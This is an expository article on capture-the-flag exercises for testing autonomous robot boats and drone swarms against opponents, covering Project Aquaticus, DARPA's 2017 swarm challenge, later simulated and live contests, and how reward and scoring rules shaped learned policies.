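# Drone Capture the Flag and Other Games for Testing Autonomous Systems Against Adversaries

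## What a game-based adversarial exercise is

An adversarial exercise is a test in which an opponent chooses its moves to make the tested system or team fail. When the two sides play by fixed rules for a result an onlooker can count, the exercise is also a game. Engineers and armed forces use such games to test drones, robot boats and the people who command them. The game they have documented best is capture the flag, in which each side tries to take the other's flag and guard its own. The robot-boat version, Aquaticus, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015 and moved to the US Military Academy in 2019, according to West Point's *Project Aquaticus*. In 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which student teams fielded up to 25 drones a side. Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) describes the contest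 as a new generation of capture the flag.

A boat that follows a route well on an empty lake may do badly once another boat blocks the route on purpose. For roughly this reason, Beason, Novitzky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, wanted to challenge the assumption that the other machines around an autonomous system will be harmless and cooperative.

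An exercise can have an opponent without having a flag to capture. In Project Flytrap 5.0, which the US Army ran in Lithuania in the spring of 2026, soldiers tested more than 50 products, most of them for finding or stopping drones, against a live opposing force. The Department of War's *Defeating the Swarm* (2026) quotes Major Jared Whitaker, who led the assessment, as saying that "in some ways failure is still success", since manufacturers can fix a fault before soldiers depend on the equipment.

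### The parts of an exercise

A game-based exercise has an arena, vehicles, rules, an arbiter, a score, an opponent and a record. Aquaticus has all of them in a fairly simple form.

In Project Aquaticus, small uncrewed boats play capture the flag on a rectangle of water, 160 metres by 80, on the Charles River at MIT or on Lake Popolopen near West Point. *Project Aquaticus Mechanics and Integration*, a lecture by Benjamin and Novitzky for people learning to program the boats, explains that the flags are anchored buoys, while the captures and the edges of the field exist only in software. In the early years, each team had two robots and two people in motorised kayaks; the later competitions use only robots.

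Besides the rules of play, there are rules to keep the boats from damaging one another. Beason and colleagues required every entry in their October 2023 competition to run two behaviours at all times. One slowly brings a stray boat back into the field. The other stops a boat when another comes too close, so that people with remote controls can separate them.

The arbiter is the person or computer that sees the whole game, rules on tags and captures, and keeps the score. In Aquaticus it is a computer on the shore. *Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026) explains that the boats report their GPS positions by radio, and the shoreside computer handles each request for a tag or a flag and sends the updated game state to every boat. A boat must therefore request a flag, and the request can be refused; MIT's manual for the flag-management program includes a setting for the message that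 follows a failed attempt. In other contests, people do part of this work. At the Swarm Drone Challenge, held at the Berlin air show in June 2026, a jury judged innovation, technical execution and operational capability, according to ILA Berlin's *Drone Pavilion*.

The designer decides what counts towards the score. GTRI's *Capture the Flag Scenario*, the documentation for a simulated version of the game, suggests a weighted sum of captured flags and captured opponents as one option.

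The opponent may be a person, another team's software or a program that the organisers supply. An exercise is free play if the opposing side may choose its own tactics instead of following a script. Some opponents in these games are scripted. The default opponent in the 2023 competition sent one boat straight at the other team's flag and kept its second boat circling in front of its own flag, whatever the other team did.

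An exercise needs a record that can be analyzed afterward, because without one it shows little more than who won. Aquaticus boats log their positions, their tag requests and the score, and a replay program redraws the whole game from those files. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment* (2026) reports that an Army ground team at Flytrap collected instrument data on the equipment and paired it with the opinions of the soldiers who had used the equipment.

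### Demonstrations, benchmarks, wargames and red teams

Several other kinds of event resemble these exercises, including scripted demonstrations, in which a company or armed force chooses a task beforehand and shows that a system can carry it out. At the same Berlin air show, Airbus (2026) demonstrated drones that flew two surveillance missions and divided the work among themselves. The autonomy may well have been real, but the company's account doesn't mention anyone trying to disrupt the missions, so the flight is evidence that the drones can do the task but not of how they would perform if someone interfered.

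A fixed benchmark sets the same task for everyone and measures how well each does. For example, the US standards institute NIST validated 20 standard test methods for drones and their remote pilots at a conference in Georgia in October 2021, as summarised in its *2021.10 UTAC Conference, Guardian Centers, Perry, GA*. The great advantage of a standard task is that it does not learn or adapt, so results can be compared from year to year. In a game, the difficulty depends partly on the opponent, so a score means little unless the reader knows who the opponent was.

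In a tabletop wargame, opposing players make free decisions, but the forces are imaginary. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* cites the analyst Peter Perla, who defines a wargame as a model or simulation that "does not involve the activities of actual military forces". *Types of Wargame*, also from Wargame Developments, describes the classic example, the nineteenth-century Kriegsspiel. The red and blue players sat in separate rooms while an umpire in a third room decided what had happened. Umpires at first followed elaborate rules, but these took too long, so they later relied on their own judgement of the military probabilities. Kriegsspiel tests commanders' judgement but cannot show that a boat drifts in a current. Simulated Aquaticus is a borderline case because no boat moves there either, but it tests a program that could go on to steer a real one.

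Red teaming is harder to separate from a game-based adversarial exercise. In red teaming, people act as the enemy and search a system, plan or organisation for weaknesses. *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (2017) describes an example set in a smartphone factory. A red team attacks the computers, a blue team keeps them running, and a white team checks each side's claims before awarding points. Red gets 10 points for remote control of a company computer and wins outright if it halts the production line. The contest has rules, an arbiter and a score, so it is both red teaming and an adversarial exercise. Its sides have different jobs and the prize is what the defenders want to protect, whereas in capture the flag both teams attack and defend under the same rules, and the flag has no value outside the game.

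### Two games with one name

In computer security, "capture the flag" means a contest to find or defend hidden strings of text, called flags. *Capture-The-Flag Competitions*, a summary by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), describes flags as usually random strings inside the challenges, which contestants find to raise their score. *CTF for education* (2026) dates the contests to the late 1990s. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* announces a student contest in which a flag is the letters "ictf" followed by a sentence in curly brackets. Contestants submit the flag to the server to prove they solved the challenge.

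ENISA names two common formats for capture-the-flag contests. In Jeopardy contests, teams solve separate puzzles, and in Attack-Defence contests, they attack one another's systems while protecting their own. A Jeopardy puzzle is closer to a fixed benchmark because no opponent reacts to the solver. Attack-Defence is more like the field game, and ENISA considers it closer to wargames and better suited to professional training.

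Drones appear in both kinds of game. In Berlin the players were swarms, groups of vehicles that coordinate among themselves. At DefCamp, a security conference in Romania, drones are the targets. DefCamp's *[ NO_CARRIER ]* invites visitors to collect flags by breaking into radio links and flight controllers, and finally to hijack a drone in the air. Both events take place in a cage, and either could be called drone capture the flag. A game run by a military isn't necessarily the field game either. The U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF THE MARINE CORPS CYBER GAMES* (2026) invites marines to a capture-the-flag competition that is wholly about defending computer networks. From here on, "capture the flag" on its own means the field game.

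### One game of Aquaticus

Two blue boats play against two red boats on a field split into two halves of 80 by 80 metres, each containing one team's flag and home base. A blue boat crosses into the red half and heads for the red flag. Once it is within 10 metres of the flag's buoy, it requests the flag. The shoreside computer grants the request, and blue scores 1 point for a *grab*.

The blue boat must now carry the flag back to its base. A red boat can *tag* it by coming within 10 metres, as long as both boats are on red's side of the line and the red boat is not itself tagged. If the blue boat is tagged, the flag goes back to its buoy and the boat must return to its base before it can do anything else, but blue keeps the point for the grab. If the blue boat reaches its base with the flag, it makes a *capture*, worth 2 more points. A boat that leaves the field also counts as tagged.

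In the games that Crowley and colleagues ran on the Charles River, a boat that had just tagged an opponent had to wait 30 seconds before it could tag again. *SPLASH!* (2025) simulates the game with the same wait and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, so an attacker can cover 45 metres, more than half the depth of a team's side, before the defender can make another tag. One attacker can therefore let a defender tag it to clear the way for its partner.

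Suppose that by the end blue has made 4 grabs and turned 2 of them into captures. Its score is

4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 points.

The two successful runs earned 3 points each and the two that ended in a tag earned 1 each, for the same total of 8. These are also the average figures per game that Beason and colleagues report for the rule-based boats in their 2023 competition. A tag earns no points, but it denies the other side the 2 points for a capture. The scoring has changed little in later papers. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) also uses 1 point for a grab and 2 for a capture, with three boats a side. But Crowley and colleagues decide the winner by captures alone. Under their rule, a team with four grabs and no captures loses to a team with one grab and one capture, although it would win 4 to 3 on points.

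### What steers the boats

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does next. Beason and colleagues write it as

π: S → Π(A)

where S is the set of possible states of the game (the positions and headings of all the boats), A is the set of actions open to one boat (a speed and a heading), and Π(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. A policy may thus leave some of the choice to chance. The menu of actions can be short. In one version of Pyquaticus, the open-source simulator in which researchers train policies for Aquaticus, a boat has 17: it can stop, or it can combine one of two speeds with one of eight directions.

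In *rule-based autonomy*, people write the policy by hand as a set of behaviours and conditions for switching between them. One ready-made defender waits in the middle of its own territory until an opponent comes near, then chases the opponent until tagging it or driving it off. The boats use MOOS-IvP, open-source control software that can run several behaviours at once, each with a weight, and searches for the heading and speed that best serve them together. In the sample settings that Benjamin and Novitzky teach, avoiding a collision has a weight of 300 and driving to the flag has a weight of 50, so a boat on its way to the flag will normally give way.

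The alternative is to let a computer find the policy. In *reinforcement learning* it does so by trial and error, playing many games and adjusting the policy so as to collect as much *reward* as possible. In symbols, it tries to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

up to the end of the game, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The discount bites hard in a slow game. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 500 steps from now is worth less than 1 today.

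A policy learns to increase its reward, which is separate from the score that decides the game. In the default settings of Pyquaticus, a boat that leaves the field loses 100 units of reward, as many as it would gain for a capture, but loses no points. A policy can also learn without a reward, by imitation. Crowley and colleagues trained theirs on 50 simulated games in which people played one side.

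Beason and colleagues call capture the flag a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. This is true of the margin between the scores, though not of the points themselves, since both teams can score. If blue wins by 8 to 5, blue is 3 ahead and red is 3 behind, so their margins add up to zero. A team that cares only about the margin gains nothing by bargaining with its opponent, which is what a tester wants from an adversary.

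All of this can happen in *simulated play*, where a computer calculates the boats, the water and the rulings, or in *live play*, with physical boats on a real river. Learning happens in simulation because it is cheap and many games can run side by side. Work then usually moves to live play. The call for the *Maritime Capture the Flag (MCTF) Competition* (2025), an annual contest that grew out of Aquaticus, asked entrants to program three boats to play first in simulation and then on the water. Crowley and colleagues added a stage in between, in which the policy drove the boats' own control software while the boats were still simulated. The difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on physical vehicles is the *sim-to-real gap*.

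### Why testers choose this game

Much of the game's appeal comes from the conflict its rules create between attack and defense. A boat guarding its own flag cannot capture the other team's, but sending every boat to attack leaves the flag undefended. A person or program must decide how many boats attack and how many defend, and keep adjusting the split as boats are tagged out and return. A race or surveillance flight need not involve this decision.

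The players also lack some information. In the simulated version in *SPLASH!*, each boat can observe the distance and direction of every other boat and whether it is tagged, but not what it intends to do. One entry in the 2023 competition waited up to about two minutes to see whether its opponent would cross the midline before classing that opponent as a defender, and a cleverer opponent could have exploited the wait.

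*The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) adds communication within the team, safe autonomy and *sparse rewards* to the list of difficulties. Rewards are sparse when nearly all moves earn nothing and success comes only after a long series of them, so a learning program struggles to tell which moves led to it. Researchers also used the same field, with people in the kayaks, to study how far humans trust their robot teammates and how much attention the robots required from them.

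The game is also easy to repeat, and its events are easy to count. A tagged boat is out of play only until it drives home, and no boat has to be sunk. Beason and colleagues fitted 22 games into a little over three and a half hours of play and tallied grabs, captures and tags for every type of entry.

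## How drone swarms play capture the flag

The robot boats of Aquaticus can float at the start line until everyone is ready, but a fixed-wing drone starts draining its battery as soon as it takes off. In a large swarm, the first aircraft may have to land soon after the last one launches. Before large swarms could play capture the flag, someone had to work out how to launch them fast enough.

### Fifty aircraft and no opponent

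The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy university in California, proposed a tournament between swarms of 50 aircraft in *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition*. The teams would compete for control of the air while protecting something valuable on the ground, attacking the other team's, or both. The school began by flying a single swarm of 50 on 27 August 2015 at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California. *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (Hunsaker, 2015) reports that the school had set its previous record of 30 five weeks earlier.

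*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed measurements from that flight. Each aircraft was a foam wing 1.45 metres across, assembled almost entirely from hobby parts with a target cost of $1,000, and could fly for about 50 minutes. The team estimated that it had to launch one every 30 to 45 seconds to leave the swarm time to operate, and it averaged 33.5 seconds. Launching all 50 still took just over 28 minutes, more than half of the first aircraft's battery life. All 50 were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds. The launcher could launch an aircraft nearly every three seconds, so most of the delay presumably came from loading and final checks.

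The work on the ground took far longer than the flight. At 20 minutes per aircraft, one crew would have needed more than sixteen hours to inspect 50 of them. The team set up three parallel stations and cut each check to less than 10 minutes. It also prepared 68 aircraft, because the team had learned from experience to ready four for every three it wanted to fly. Only one aircraft had a problem in the air. The crew landed it by hand and launched a replacement, which made 51 flights in all.

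Radio communication was a bigger worry. Each aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second, and Chung and colleagues counted how many of these messages the others received. With the whole fleet on the ground, six to ten messages a second generally got through. Once 25 aircraft were up, almost no messages passed between those in the air and those still waiting. When all 50 were flying in two separate groups of 25, messages crossed between the groups again, but at lower rates than within them. Chung and colleagues think distance is the likely reason.

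Lost messages mattered because each aircraft chose its own leader, picking the highest aircraft according to the information it had about the group. If two aircraft had received different messages, they could follow different leaders, and the group might split without being ordered to.

The size of the swarm also changed the operators' work. In earlier trials with ordinary control screens, handling more than five or six aircraft at once overwhelmed the school's operators. For the flight of 50, one person monitored the health of all the aircraft and another gave orders to the swarm as a whole.

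### The first matches

Flying in formation unopposed does not test whether a swarm can outwit an opponent. Duane Davis, a researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, said his team decided that competition was the way to encourage better swarm behaviours. The school says it tested ten aircraft against ten on 3 November 2016. An aircraft captured the flag by landing within a set distance of it, and defenders tried to stop attackers by tagging them in the air. An Aquaticus boat has to carry the flag home to complete a capture, but these aircraft only had to land near it, so a team could send them on one-way trips.

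On 9 February 2017, NPS played the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), again with ten aircraft a side. A line divided the airspace between the teams, and a Wi-Fi network gave every aircraft a three-dimensional picture of the battle. During the event, GTRI's staff at the field emailed new code to colleagues in Georgia, who checked it on powerful computers and sent it back for loading. The day's results therefore reflect the engineers' work during the event as much as any fixed policy.

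The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) won one match, tied one and lost one, according to its own account, which doesn't include scores. Ray Buettner, a professor at the school, said that the swarms had executed their behaviours "perfectly", by which he meant that they had produced the data the researchers needed. He added that the analysis was only beginning. The school also reported that the two groups were still working together to eliminate radio noise on their networks.

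Kevin Jones, who coordinated the school's launches, saw no significant technical difference between flying swarms of ten and flying 50 against 50, but the next contest gave some reason to doubt that view.

### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

DARPA's contest took place at Camp Roberts over three days in April 2017. More than 40 students from the US Military Academy, the Naval Academy and the Air Force Academy competed in teams of 11 to 21. They had less than eight months to learn to run a swarm. DARPA supplied all the hardware and much of the software, and GTRI built 144 aircraft for the event. Timothy Chung, who had led the 50-aircraft work at NPS, managed the contest for DARPA.

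DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017) sets out the rules. Two teams played inside the Battle Cube, a block of airspace 500 metres on a side and 78 metres above the ground. A drone flying at 18 metres per second, the cruising speed of the NPS aircraft in 2015, would cross it in about 28 seconds. Each team had 20 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 quadcopters. For each of two 30-minute rounds, it chose a mixed fleet of up to 25 and could keep another five in reserve. Each team's flag was a large inflatable target on the ground.

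A team could score in the air, on the ground or by good logistics:

- An air-to-air tag was a hit on an opponent's drone with a simulated weapon.
- An air-to-ground tag was a physical landing on the opponent's flag.
- The logistics points rewarded a team for launching as many aircraft as possible, as quickly as possible, and keeping them up as long as possible.

The drones tagged each other without firing anything. DARPA describes an air-to-air tag as a virtual weapon hitting a sensor on the other aircraft, and later clarified that the sensors were virtual too. According to Georgia Tech, every vehicle had information about all the others. A computer could therefore, in principle, judge a shot from the positions of the two aircraft. DARPA's statements don't give the range or angle that counted as a hit, or the chance that a shot missed. A landing on the flag is less open to interpretation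 because a real aircraft has to come down in the right place.

Before the contest, no team had flown more than four aircraft at the same time. On the first day they flew 20 a side. These are the results in DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017):

| Match | Team | Fixed-wing | Quadcopters | Air-to-air tags | Landings on flag | Score |
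|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Air Force | 10 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 58 |
| 23 April | Army | 15 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| 24 April | Navy | 11 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 70 |
| 24 April | Army | 17 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 37 |
| 25 April | Navy | 20 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 86 |
| 25 April | Air Force | 18 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 81 |

The Naval Academy won both its matches and with them the competition. The last was close, and the lead changed four times.

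Across the three matches, the teams made 80 air-to-air tags and only 19 landings on a flag. Air Force won its first match without touching Army's flag. Judging by these figures, much of the play in this modified version of capture the flag was aerial combat.

In the match between Navy and Army, quadcopters made up 17 of the 45 drones but accounted for only one of the 24 air-to-air tags. This is weak evidence against quadcopters in general, because a team may have given them other work, such as guarding or staying aloft for points. Still, for the final, Navy increased its fixed-wing aircraft from 11 to 20 and added only one quadcopter.

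Numbers and launch speed both seem to have mattered. DARPA says Air Force beat Army because it could gather a larger swarm quickly, although both teams fielded 20 aircraft. Don Davis, who headed GTRI's robotics division, said the team that got into the air first had an advantage. GTRI allowed no more than about 30 seconds for each launch. At that pace, launching 30 aircraft one after another takes 15 minutes, half of a round. The larger fleet did not always win, however, as Navy beat Army with 20 aircraft against 25.

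DARPA gives the total scores but not the value of a tag, so readers can't tell how many points each team earned by fighting and how many by launching. In the final, Navy had one more air-to-air tag and two more landings than Air Force, and won by 5 points. Either those three successes were together worth 5 points or less, or Air Force made up part of the difference by launching faster or staying in the air longer.

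The one technical failure DARPA reports also happened in the final. With 60 aircraft in the air, including reserves, the experimental network reached its limits, and both teams found it harder to send commands and update their tactics. Jones's optimism about 50 against 50 therefore looks premature. The network problems may also have affected play, because a team whose drones could carry on sensibly without new orders would have suffered less. The final probably tested that ability as well as the students' tactics.

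### What the swarms tried

DARPA gave the students some example tactics, and the students wrote more. One tactic in use was *Greedy Shooter*, which GTRI developed in its simulator SCRIMMAGE. Each drone chases the nearest enemy. The drones don't coordinate, so several may chase the same target while other enemies fly past. Kevin DeMarco, who led the work on the simulator, put the tactic's success rate in simulation at 50 percent. In a rival method, the drones have no leader and negotiate which drone takes which target.

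*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tactics supplied to the academies by how the drones chose a target and how they flew towards it. With local targeting, each drone picks the closest enemy. With global targeting, an algorithm assigns the enemies so that no two drones go after the same one. A drone can then fly towards the enemy's current position (pursuit) or towards the point where the two will meet (interception).

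The gain from interception is easy to calculate. Suppose an enemy 100 metres away crosses at right angles at 10 metres per second, and our drone flies at 18 metres per second. If the drone heads straight for the meeting point, the time *t* satisfies

(18*t*)² = 100² + (10*t*)²

so *t* is about 6.7 seconds. If it keeps turning towards the enemy's current position, it ends up in a tail chase and needs about 8.0 seconds. Over that extra second or so, the enemy covers another 13 metres towards the flag.

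Clark and colleagues report that global targeting and interception both improved performance in the challenge, and that the number of drones played a major role. The finding about tactics is unsurprising, as they note, but sharing out targets requires the drones to agree on where everyone is. In the Battle Cube they had that information, at least while the network held up. Georgia Tech points out that they would not have it in real combat, and GTRI was using its simulator to find out how much of it a swarm needs for sharing out targets to be worthwhile. GTRI's researchers were also comparing swarm tactics with the old wingman system, in which two aircraft work as a pair, and found that the pair had advantages over some more complicated algorithms.

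Three matches can't settle such questions, and Clark and colleagues judge that flying many more would take prohibitive resources, above all working hours, so the follow-up has been done in simulation. *Trade-off Analysis of Large-Scale Swarm Engagements* (Redder, 2022), a master's-level study of the challenge's algorithms at NPS, confirmed the challenge's qualitative findings. Clark, Redder and others then built a simplified model of the best-performing combination. Attackers scatter at random speeds and in random directions, and defenders have to catch them all. The model assigns the nearest defender to the attacker that has travelled farthest, then the nearest remaining defender to the next farthest, and so on. It repeats the assignment at every time step, and any attacker that comes within weapon range is eliminated at once.

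Up to a certain number of attackers, the defenders cope well: doubling the attackers lengthens the job by only about 19 percent. Beyond that number, the time grows in proportion to the attackers. Clark and colleagues call the turning point the defending swarm's *effective size*. If speeds and acceleration stay fixed, it follows

*N*_eff ∝ *R* × *N*^(3/2)

where *N* is the number of defenders and *R* is their weapon range. Doubling the range doubles the effective size, but doubling the number of drones multiplies it by about 2.8.

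By this rule, a swarm of 25 should count for about 40 percent more than a swarm of 20, yet Navy's 20 beat Army's 25. The modelled attackers only run away, whereas Navy's drones shot back, so the result does not contradict the rule. In another of the paper's simulations, where both sides shoot, the effective size grows only in direct proportion to the number of drones. Clark and colleagues say that their laws describe the models, and that checking them against hardware is a separate task. Changing the algorithm can also matter more than changing the fleet. In one simulated engagement, an optimiser planning the defenders' routes needed five of the ten available drones, while the original algorithm used all ten. However, the optimiser may be too slow to use during a fight.

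*Zero to Swarm* (Brick, Lanham and colleagues, 2018) documents some of the students' work, including a series of virtual practice matches before the live contest and the year's hardware, tactics, tests and results. This makes the Service Academies Swarm Challenge much better documented than most contests of its kind, although DARPA's statements cover successes far more fully than failures.

### Swarm and Search

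In 2021 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a capture-the-flag contest entirely in simulation. It was the second Swarm and Search challenge; the first was in 2019. Competitors wrote programs to control a small swarm of drones in a version of SCRIMMAGE, the simulator the academy teams had used. Buildings served as obstacles.

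A team won by taking the opponent's flag and bringing it back to its own base, which made the game closer to the playground version than DARPA's contest was. A drone that reached the flag still had to survive the trip back, and the opponent knew where it was going. The Air Force Research Laboratory expected programs to learn when to choose speed over stealth and when to attack or defend, and to use a memory of recent events to adapt.

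The contest opened in early May. Teams first played friendly matches, which let them see how their programs reacted to other teams' programs. The best five advanced to a single-elimination final on 20 August, where the audience would hear each team explain its strategy and watch a visualisation of its program at work.

SCRIMMAGE can simulate a match thousands of times, faster than real time, so the organisers could have reported how often each program beat each of the others. AFRL's announcement, issued before the final, includes no results from the friendly matches. The organisers expected only resilient and adaptable programs to succeed, but they gave no match data to support this. The reporting may be thin because of the event's purpose, which Mick Hitchcock, who managed the challenge for AFRL, described as "less about the technology and more about partnering" with Dstl, universities and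 small businesses.

### The Swarm Drone Challenge

The final of the Swarm Drone Challenge, held before an audience at the Berlin air show on 11 June 2026, again used physical drones, this time in a cage. The German start-up centre brigkAIR and the missile maker MBDA Germany organised it to test communication within a swarm and coordination between different types of aircraft. Each team's autonomous drones shared information without human intervention, according to the broadcaster DW, and tried to capture the opponent's boxes, which served as flags. Drones' *Swarm Drone Challenge 2026 launched* connects these skills to future search, inspection and surveillance missions.

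Swarms in the Berlin cage needed more autonomy than those at the academies because they had to respond to their opponents without direct external control. The academy students could send commands and change tactics during a match.

Sixteen teams from eleven nations competed and learned from one another over eight months before the final, according to *„Capture the Flag“ with UAS swarms* in the trade magazine Drones. An earlier notice in Drones, *Swarm Drone Challenge 2026*, listed eleven teams, perhaps because someone confused teams with nations. It is also unclear whether the event was the second in the series, as Drones reports, or the third, as brigkAIR announced.

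Flying Algorithms, a team from Abu Dhabi, won the 50,000-euro prize. It had also won the competition two years earlier. The German team toBE defined came second. Skymind and Mach Mind shared third place, and two more German teams shared fifth. Shared places are typical of a knockout tournament, where teams that lose in the same round finish level, but Drones doesn't explain how the organisers decided them.

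It is also unclear how much of the ranking came from play, because tactical performance was only one of the jury's four criteria. Drones praises the winners' strategy and precise flying but doesn't give match scores or the number of boxes captured or drones lost, so readers can't tell whether Flying Algorithms beat its opponents by a wide margin in the cage, or won narrowly and impressed the jury in other ways.

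## How the score shapes what machines do

A jury like Berlin's can judge a match after it ends, but a policy that learns by trial and error needs a reward, which is a number given after each of many thousands of moves. Someone has to choose those numbers in advance, and the policy's reward can rise even when its score in the game does not.

The simplest design gives one unit of reward for each point. In capture the flag, an untrained boat learns little from this reward at first, because it moves more or less at random and hardly ever brings the flag home. Designers therefore add rewards for events that tend to win or save points, such as tagging an opponent, and penalties for events they want to avoid. Each addition is a guess about what helps a team win, and if the guess is poor, a policy can collect more reward while scoring fewer points.

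### The October 2023 competition

Something like this may have happened in the competition that Beason and colleagues describe. Six teams from universities and defence organisations played its 22 games over two weeks, with two boats a side. MIT's Marine Autonomy Lab wrote rules for its boats by hand. Other participants, including the US Naval Research Laboratory, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the British and Australian defence laboratories, trained policies by reinforcement learning in Pyquaticus. The scripted default opponent served as a baseline. These are the averages per game:

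| Type of entry | Games | Grabs | Captures | Tags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Default opponent | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Learned policies | 20 | under 1 | under 1 | 3 | under 1 |

Even the default opponent, which never reacted to anything, scored more than five times as much as the learned policies. Yet the learned policies made as many tags as the rule-based boats. The learned policies spent their games close to the side borders or near their own flag, and when two of them played each other, they often guarded their flags and rarely engaged. This defensive play reduced the number of captures against them, but because grabs earn points and tags do not, a team that only defends can at best draw.

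Beason and colleagues attribute the boats' caution to sparse rewards and the long chains of actions needed to earn them. During training, the boats rarely grabbed a flag and even more rarely brought one home, so training gave them little incentive to take risks.

Some entrants tried to shorten the chain of decisions. Their policies chose among six previously trained behaviours, such as guarding the flag, retreating or shielding a teammate, instead of steering directly. A single decision to go for the flag then replaced many speed and heading choices. These policies learned sensible play sooner and were slightly less cautious, but they still tended to guard too much or do nothing. Other entrants trained on a series of increasingly difficult tasks (*curriculum learning*), which also helped but didn't make the boats play aggressively. The long chains therefore can't fully explain the caution.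 The sizes of the rewards probably mattered too, and Beason and colleagues planned to look next for rewards that would produce more aggressive play.

### What a failed attack costs

Pyquaticus came with default rewards, which make a useful example because they differ so much from the points:

| Event | Reward for the team that does it | Reward for the other team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging a boat without a flag | 100 | −100 | 0 |
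| Tagging a boat with a flag | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Grabbing a flag | 50 | −50 | 1 |
| Capturing a flag | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| Leaving the field | −100 | 0 | 0 |

A grab followed by a capture earns 150, and being tagged costs 100. Suppose a boat makes an all-or-nothing attack. With probability *p* it completes the whole trip, and otherwise a defender tags it before it reaches the flag. Its average reward is

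150*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.4. In the game's own score, the same attack earns 3*p* points on average, and a failure costs none. A boat that succeeds three times in ten therefore loses 25 units of reward per attack and gains 0.9 points. Training would teach it to stop doing something that wins games.

A boat that sometimes loses the flag on the way home must reach it more often for attacking to be worthwhile. The rule-based boats turned about half of their grabs into captures. At that rate, the 100 gained for a capture and the 100 lost to a tag cancel out on average, leaving the 50 for the grab. A boat with that record has to reach the flag more than two times in three for attacking to gain more reward than it loses.

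Defending looks much better by comparison. Three tags earn 150 to 300 units of reward but no points, while two complete trips to the flag and back earn 300 units and 6 points. Defending still carries risk in both reward and points, since the other team may take the flag. But a policy trained on these rewards could do respectably without ever crossing the midline.

The sum alone can't explain the result, because the teams changed the default rewards and Beason and colleagues don't list the new values. Changes to the test location also caused faults in the Pyquaticus entries' configuration files. These faults reduced the number of games and left the learned policies poorly integrated with the collision-avoidance behaviour. Strong winds and rough seas pushed several boats over the borders they were staying close to.

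The comparison was also uneven for reasons mostly unrelated to reinforcement learning itself. The rule-based entries came from the laboratory that develops MOOS-IvP, the boats' control software, and its team improved its rules during the first few days of the competition. Nobody can retrain a policy that quickly between games. Beason and colleagues expected the gap to shrink and called for more work before anyone draws a definitive conclusion. The table is best read as a record of what those entries did in 2023, when many of the learned policies had trouble just finding the edge of the field.

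### When collisions cost points

The first Maritime Capture the Flag competition (MCTF), in 2024, changed the score. Three simulated boats a side played for ten minutes, and a team's result was

its captures − the opponent's captures − its own collisions

where a collision meant coming within 4 metres of any other boat, friend or opponent. Grabs and tags counted only to break ties, and they counted equally.

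The 2024 rules make a good defence worth more. Suppose one team grabs the flag three times and is tagged each time, and nothing else happens. Under the 2023 rules, that team wins 3 to 0. Under the 2024 rules, neither team has a capture, the three grabs balance the three tags, and the game is a draw. The cautious policies of October 2023 would have scored less badly under the 2024 rules for the same play.

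The one-point penalty for a collision discourages both attack and defence. A boat must come within 10 metres of an opponent to tag it, but coming within 4 metres counts as a collision. At 1.5 metres per second, the top speed simulated in *SPLASH!*, two boats heading straight for each other cover the 6 metres between those limits in two seconds. A team that makes five captures, concedes one and has five collisions finishes on −1, behind a team that finishes on 1 with a single capture, none conceded and no collisions. Because both teams can lose a point in the same encounter, the game is no longer zero-sum.

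The organisers found a trade-off between winning and safety. Dasgupta and colleagues analysed the top eight entries and identified safety behaviour, such as how entries handled collisions, as a key factor separating the teams. The teams' methods ranged from multi-agent reinforcement learning to hand-written planning and search.

The published rankings fit that account. The MCTF Competition website gives an overall top five and a separate top five for captures:

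| Place | Overall | Most captures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fastforwardAI | yizhaojin |
| 2 | pakapro and abdullah_alamer | peterc |
| 3 | krakenmeister | jeff |
| 4 | wp999 | wp999 |
| 5 | jeff | mattL |

The two entries that captured the most flags did not make the overall top five, and the overall winner did not make the top five for captures. Only two entries appear in both lists. One of the high-capture entries missing from the overall list, peterc, belonged to Peter Crowley, who helped write Pyquaticus, so inexperience with the simulator probably doesn't explain its absence. The rankings alone don't show that collisions made the difference, because conceding captures lowers the score just as much, and a team that sends everyone forward may both collide and concede captures.

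For the second edition, the organisers moved the deciding games from the simulator to the water. In *FIRST CALL FOR PARTICIPATION*, Dasgupta (2025) set out a qualifying round in which each program would play the top ten teams on the current leaderboard, whereas in 2024 the organisers had supplied the opponents. The best ten would then play one another with physical boats at West Point. AAMAS's *Competitions* announces a third edition for the 2026 conference, again for teams of three and with reinforcement learning as the central problem.

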